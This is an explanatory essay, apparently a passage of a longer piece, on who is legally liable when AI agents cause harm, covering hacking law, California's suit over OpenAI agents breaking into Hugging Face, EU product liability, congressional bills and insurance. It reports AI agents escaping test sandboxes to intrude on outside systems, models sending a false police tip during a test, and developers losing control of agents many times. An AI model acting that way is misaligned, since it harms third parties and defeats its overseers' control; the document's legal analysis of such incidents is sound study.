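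The clause requires only recklessness for the damage, but the defendant must still have entered the computer intentionally. Cohen and colleagues cite two earlier cases in support. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. In 2021 another court allowed a claim against Porsche over a remote software update that had unintentionally damaged a car's system. But Morris deliberately released his program onto other people's computers and Porsche deliberately sent its update to the car, whereas OpenAI did not send its agents to Hugging Face. No court has yet decided how to assess intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

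Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to reduce an agent's safeguards, including the risks they considered and who approved it, because the record can be a defence against a charge of recklessness. This advice may make companies think harder before a test, or it may only improve their record-keeping.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own tests and found that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. It blamed a "misconfiguration" that had left the test environments connected to the internet. Anthropic's case resembles ordinary carelessness more than a deliberate risk, so a criminal case would be harder to bring, while a negligence claim might be easier. But two of the three organisations had not noticed anything, so they could not have sued until they were told.

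### Lawsuits that do not depend on intent

Hugging Face has shown little sign of wanting to punish OpenAI. OpenAI's first statement about its part in the attack (OpenAI, 2026) quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanking OpenAI for its collaboration. The two companies work in the same industry, and OpenAI offered Hugging Face access to its models to help Hugging Face improve its defences. If the direct victim prefers cooperation to a lawsuit, the threat of damages has little effect, and someone else has to demand an account.

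On 3 August a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama issued a subpoena three weeks later (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). In September a lawsuit asked a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. Its central claim is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). OpenAI says the claim is without merit.

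California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not need to prove that anyone intended to hack Hugging Face, because he relied on two broad areas of state law. These cover unfair and unlawful business practices, and public nuisances, which are activities that endanger or interfere with the public, such as polluting a river. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew that its models were dangerous and that the environment it tested them in was flawed.

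OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to its technical report and an independent one it had commissioned. The point about other laboratories is fair, but a widely known danger is easier to foresee.

California wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, they would add up to

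80 × $2,500 = $200,000,

which OpenAI would hardly notice. A court could count violations differently, for instance by the number of people misled. The other demands matter more. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

The lawsuit also shows how hard it can be to obtain an explanation. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", other public information and heavily edited messages. An ordinary victim cannot issue subpoenas before filing a lawsuit.

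### California's ban on blaming the AI

A separate California law, AB 316, has applied since 1 January 2026. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a defendant who developed, modified or used the system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This would rule out the position that the tribunal in *Moffatt* attributed to Air Canada, that a chatbot is responsible for its own actions.

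AB 316 does not by itself make anybody liable. Suppose a caterer in Sacramento has an agent order her supplies. The supplier runs out of sunflower oil, the agent orders peanut oil instead, and a wedding guest with an allergy ends up in hospital. Under AB 316, the caterer cannot defend herself by saying that the agent chose the oil. But the guest still has to prove a claim against her, and she keeps her other defences. She can dispute causation by showing that the guest ate peanuts at the bar. She can argue that the harm was unforeseeable because she had told the agent to avoid nuts and it had done so in 500 earlier orders. She can also ask the court to assign part of the fault to the supplier if it labelled the bottles badly.

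An agent's owner can no longer escape liability by arguing that the agent acted on its own, but can still argue that no reasonable person could have expected it to do what it did. This defence of unforeseeability partly restores the one the law excludes, because the more independently an agent acts, the more often its owner can argue this. In a case like the attack on Hugging Face, a California court would therefore have to examine what OpenAI knew in May, and could not end the matter just because no human had ordered the attack.

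AB 316 also does not specify which party is liable. Rutherford (2026) reported in Tech Times that an analysis by The Register, drawing on the cybersecurity lawyer Ilia Kolochenko, concluded that whoever deployed a rogue agent has to pay. Ben Hayum of the think tank Center for a New American Security told Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, that it "remains unsettled" whether developers are responsible and whether users share that responsibility. Hayum seems closer to the truth, because AB 316 prevents both the deployer who bought an agent and the developer who trained its model from blaming the agent, but still lets them blame each other.

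### Software as a product in the EU

The European Union has addressed the same problem by treating software as a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the directive should make compensation easier to obtain when commercial AI software is defective.

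Under the directive, a victim must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused the damage, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale, so the maker of a lift like the one Matthias imagined could not avoid liability merely because the fault came from the lift's own learning.

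A defect is harder to define in an agent than in a kettle. A kettle that gives its user an electric shock is plainly defective. If an agent handles 10,000 tasks well and then floods a cellar, a court has to decide whether people were entitled to expect no floods at all, or only fewer than a human would have caused. Comparing the agent with a careful person, which would suit chatbots, might help here too, but the directive does not prescribe it.

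Victims get some help proving their case. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose what it knows, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect, or a causal link, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption. It also escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could be powerful for a new kind of agent, although member states may remove it.

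The directive's greatest limitation is the narrow range of harm it covers. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. The directive excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. It also excludes purely financial loss, discrimination, and breaches of privacy.

Most of the victims in the earlier cases would therefore get nothing from the directive, even in Europe. Jake Moffatt lost money, Derek Mobley alleges discrimination, the stranger at the gym lost a place on a list, and Scott Shambaugh suffered an attack on his reputation. Hugging Face and PocketOS are companies. Dana, whose motorbike the marquee fell on, might have a claim against the makers of the agents if the agents were defective. She would not have to show that Ana, Ben or Carla had been careless.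 But if the agents ran on free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, the directive would exempt its supplier.

The European Commission had proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have helped people who had to prove fault, including those with losses the Product Liability Directive does not cover. If a victim showed that a company had breached a duty of care, the court would, under certain conditions, have presumed that the breach caused what the AI system did, unless the company proved otherwise. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Claims based on fault now depend on each country's law.

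### The case for existing American law

The Trump administration does not want new safety rules either, but for a different reason. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argue that existing liability laws would work better. Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if creators are "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

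A good argument for liability laws is that a company that expects to pay for harm can choose its own precautions, and it usually knows more about its models than any official. A regulator has to decide in advance which precautions to require, and may be wrong or out of date within months. Courts also have long experience of applying old principles to new machines. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the common law is "flexible and adaptable enough" for this.

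Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, replied that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "And yet no one could be liable under current law". He is right that this can happen. Under the hacking law, probably no one is liable if nobody intended the intrusion, and under negligence law, the company isn't liable if it took reasonable care. But a careless company can be liable for negligence, and California's lawsuit may yet succeed.

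Bessent's own words support a change in the law, because holding creators liable simply for what they build is strict liability. Ryan Calo, the University of Washington professor who thought a hacking prosecution would require recklessness, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they consider AI socially useful. Plaintiffs would have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and nobody has yet settled what counts as careful practice.

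The administration has also found that lawsuits do not work without information. On 9 October its new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. The warning followed Anthropic's disclosure that its models had sent a false tip to the police during a test. The force did not say what would happen to a company that did not disclose an incident.

### Two bills in Congress

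Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, want to extend the hacking law to people who build and run agents. 葉 (2026) reports in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that their AI Agent Accountability Act would impose both criminal and civil liability, and that Murphy warned executives could go to prison. The bill's "operators" correspond roughly to owners and deployers. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Both bills deal with harm more directly than Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act, which mainly concerns access to platforms.

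| | AI Agent Accountability Act | CLAIM Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Operators and developers | Developers |
| For what | Damage or loss from hacking | Harm that AI agents do to third parties |
| On what proof | The operator knew the agent would recklessly cause damage, or the developer lacked reasonable safeguards and knew or should have known the agent could hack | The agent caused the harm; reasonable care is no defence |
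| Criminal penalties | Yes | No, it concerns lawsuits for damages |

The Hugging Face incident shows how the two proposals differ. Under the Hawley-Murphy bill, nobody would need to prove that OpenAI intended the attack. OpenAI knew that its models could hack, since it was measuring how well they did so. The argument would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable, and a prosecutor or plaintiff would need experts to examine the sandbox, the warnings in May and the decision to resume testing. Under Trahan's draft, a plaintiff would need to prove only that OpenAI's agents had caused the loss.

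Almost any powerful model can now find flaws in software, so the Hawley-Murphy requirement that a developer should have known its agent could hack excludes very few developers. Liability would depend almost entirely on what counts as a reasonable safeguard. Such vague standards are common in civil cases, where a company that misjudges one pays money. They are more troubling in criminal law, where an engineer might go to prison for failing to meet a standard the industry has not yet worked out.

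The bill is also limited to hacking. It might cover what Andrew's agent did at the gym, although Andrew did not know what it would do. It would not cover a defamatory article or a wrong order of peanut oil.

Trahan's draft leaves less to argue about but puts the cost on developers, who do not choose how customers use their models. As with the platform in Dana's case, making one party pay would give the others less reason to be careful. Holding a developer liable for an agent a stranger built on a model the developer gave away would be equally awkward. Axios describes a business that builds an agent on an open model, runs it on a cloud provider's computers and harms another company with it.

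Neither bill appears to have become law. Reports differ on whether the senators have introduced theirs. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* on 1 October that they had, but the next day LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, described only plans to do so. Trahan published her proposal as draft legislation on 7 October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, and it was still a draft in mid-October.

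Other proposals would apply strict liability more narrowly. Ohm recommended that the Senate apply it to deaths and serious physical injuries connected with AI hacking. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has written a model bill that would apply it to the developers of the most powerful systems if those systems cause a catastrophe. The group argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence about design and training is "locked inside" a few laboratories. It adds that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies, which can do little to test or repair the model.

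The law professor Anat Lior thinks courts can often manage without that evidence. If a self-driving car runs a red light, she told Axios, a court may infer fault from the event itself. The same inference would be reasonable if an agent broke into a hospital's computers, but less convincing if it gave slightly bad advice or deleted a file for reasons that might have been sound.

### What the choice of rule changes

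In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if even reasonable care leaves a risk to third parties. A numerical example shows why it might not be.

Suppose an owner can send an agent out overnight to collect prices from other companies' websites. Each run is worth $60 to the owner. There is a 1% chance that the agent will crash a stranger's online shop and cause a loss of $10,000. For $40 the owner can have someone check the agent's plan and limit what it can do, which reduces the chance to 0.4%. The average loss per run is therefore

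without care: 0.01 × 10,000 = $100

with care: 0.004 × 10,000 = $40.

Care costs $40 and prevents $60 of losses on average, so it is worth taking. But even a careful run costs society more than it is worth:

60 − 40 − 40 = −$20.

The best result would be for the owner not to run the agent, but whether that happens depends on the liability rule. The table shows the average value of each choice to society and to the owner.

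| | No run | Run with care | Run without care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $0 | −$20 | −$40 |
| Owner under negligence | $0 | +$20 | −$40 |
| Owner under strict liability | $0 | −$20 | −$40 |
| Strictly liable owner with only $5,000 | $0 | $0 | +$10 |

Under negligence, a careful owner pays nothing when the shop crashes. The owner makes a $20 profit after spending $40 on care, and so runs the agent, while strangers bear an average loss of $40. Under strict liability the owner would bear that loss, and so leaves the agent off. A court could in theory find that running the agent at all was negligent, but courts mostly ask which precautions the defendant took, and seldom whether the activity was worthwhile. The economist Steven Shavell made this argument in 1980 about activities in general, such as how much people drive.

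Strict liability would prevent only the runs that cost more than they are worth. If the run were worth $100 to the owner, the owner would take care, pay for the occasional crash and still come out $20 ahead on average, as would society.

A serious objection is that owners do not receive all the benefits of what they do. Suppose the $60 run also gives shoppers $30 worth of useful price comparisons. A careful run would then be worth $10 to society, but the strictly liable owner would still expect to lose $20 and would not run it. Calo's remark about socially useful technology reflects a similar concern. This concern is a stronger reason to subsidise useful agents or exempt particular uses than to make the owner of the crashed shop pay for the shoppers' benefit.

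The last row of the table is more worrying for supporters of strict liability. An owner who has only $5,000 cannot pay more than that, however large the loss. On average, the owner now expects to pay $50 without care and only $20 with care, so the calculations become

without care: 60 − 50 = $10

with care: 60 − 40 − 20 = $0.

Under strict liability, the owner runs the agent without care, which is the worst result for society. When a crash happens, the shop gets $5,000 and bears the other half of the loss. Under negligence, the same owner would take care, because that would bring in $20 instead of $10. Strict liability can thus make a poor owner less careful than negligence would, even though it works better on a rich one.

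Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because a court cannot enforce a judgment for money that the defendant does not have. It matters for agents because almost anyone can run one, and an agent can do far more damage than its owner can pay for. A company with little money, such as a thinly funded A-corp, has the same incentives. One advantage of making developers pay, as Trahan proposes, is that a developer such as OpenAI can pay for a crashed shop, though perhaps not for a crashed power grid.

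### Why insurance might have to be compulsory

Insurance can put a poor owner in the position of a rich one. Suppose the law lets nobody run such an agent without a policy that covers the full $10,000. An insurer that ignores its own costs and profit would charge $40 for a run with care and $100 for one without. The owner's calculation becomes

with care: 60 − 40 − 40 = −$20

without care: 60 − 100 = −$40

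and the owner again leaves the agent switched off. The $100 run, on the other hand, would still go ahead with care, and the shop would receive full compensation if something went wrong.

The owner with $5,000 would not buy this policy voluntarily, because a careless run without insurance brings in $10. Most countries require drivers to have insurance for much the same reason. A driver with no savings can ruin a stranger's life but has little to lose financially.

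This calculation assumes that the insurer knows whether the owner takes care. If it charged everyone $40, an owner could skip checking the agent's plan and make $20 on each run, while the insurer lost $60. The insurer would soon have to charge everyone $100, and careful owners would get no reward. It therefore has to inspect what the agent can do, read its logs and perhaps test it with realistic tasks. This would make the insurer a kind of auditor, with its own money at stake and the power to refuse cover.

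ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report on liability for AI agents, called for more work on combining different approaches. The example suggests one combination, in which strict liability discourages runs that are not worth their cost and compulsory insurance keeps the rule effective against owners with little money. The combination works only if insurers are willing to sell the policies.

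### Insurers are excluding AI

Many insurers have been moving in the opposite direction. Companies usually rely on general liability policies that don't mention AI, so a policy might cover an agent's mistake because nobody had excluded it. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording used by much of the American industry, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from such policies. One clause excludes injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. A narrower one excludes only harms such as defamation.

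The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability policies. It would remove cover for any claim connected with the use, deployment or development of AI by anyone. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions.

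Insurers can choose whether to add these clauses, and one that does may sell the cover back for a higher price. But a small business could easily renew its policy without noticing the new clause. If the Sacramento caterer's policy contained one, the guest with the allergy might be suing a business that could not pay the hospital bill.

Insurers have two reasons for caution. They have few past claims from which to work out a price, and unlike car crashes, failures of AI agents may happen all at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 owners for one careful run each. It collects

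10,000 × $40 = $400,000

in premiums. If the failures are independent, it can expect about 40 claims of $10,000, which the premiums would just cover. But if every owner's agent uses the same model, and a flaw in that model makes them all fail together, the insurer owes

10,000 × $10,000 = $100 million.

The average cost per policy is the same in both cases, but the second insurer would go bankrupt. Large insurers can spread ordinary risks across regions and industries, but this helps less when the same few developers supply the models used in all of them.

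Some companies sell AI insurance. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI tool performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. This rewards testing and gives the insurer a baseline. But if an agent was expected to fail once in 250 runs, it would be performing normally when it crashed the shop, and such a policy might not pay for the crash.

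If a government made insurance compulsory while insurers were still excluding AI, it could in effect ban many agents, including useful ones. It could first require cover only for agents that can move money, control equipment or enter other people's systems, and only up to a fixed amount. For the largest losses it might need something like the American system for nuclear power, in which each reactor's operator buys private insurance and all the operators contribute to a common fund if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. AI developers could contribute to such a fund in proportion to how widely people use their models, since a flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims on the same day.
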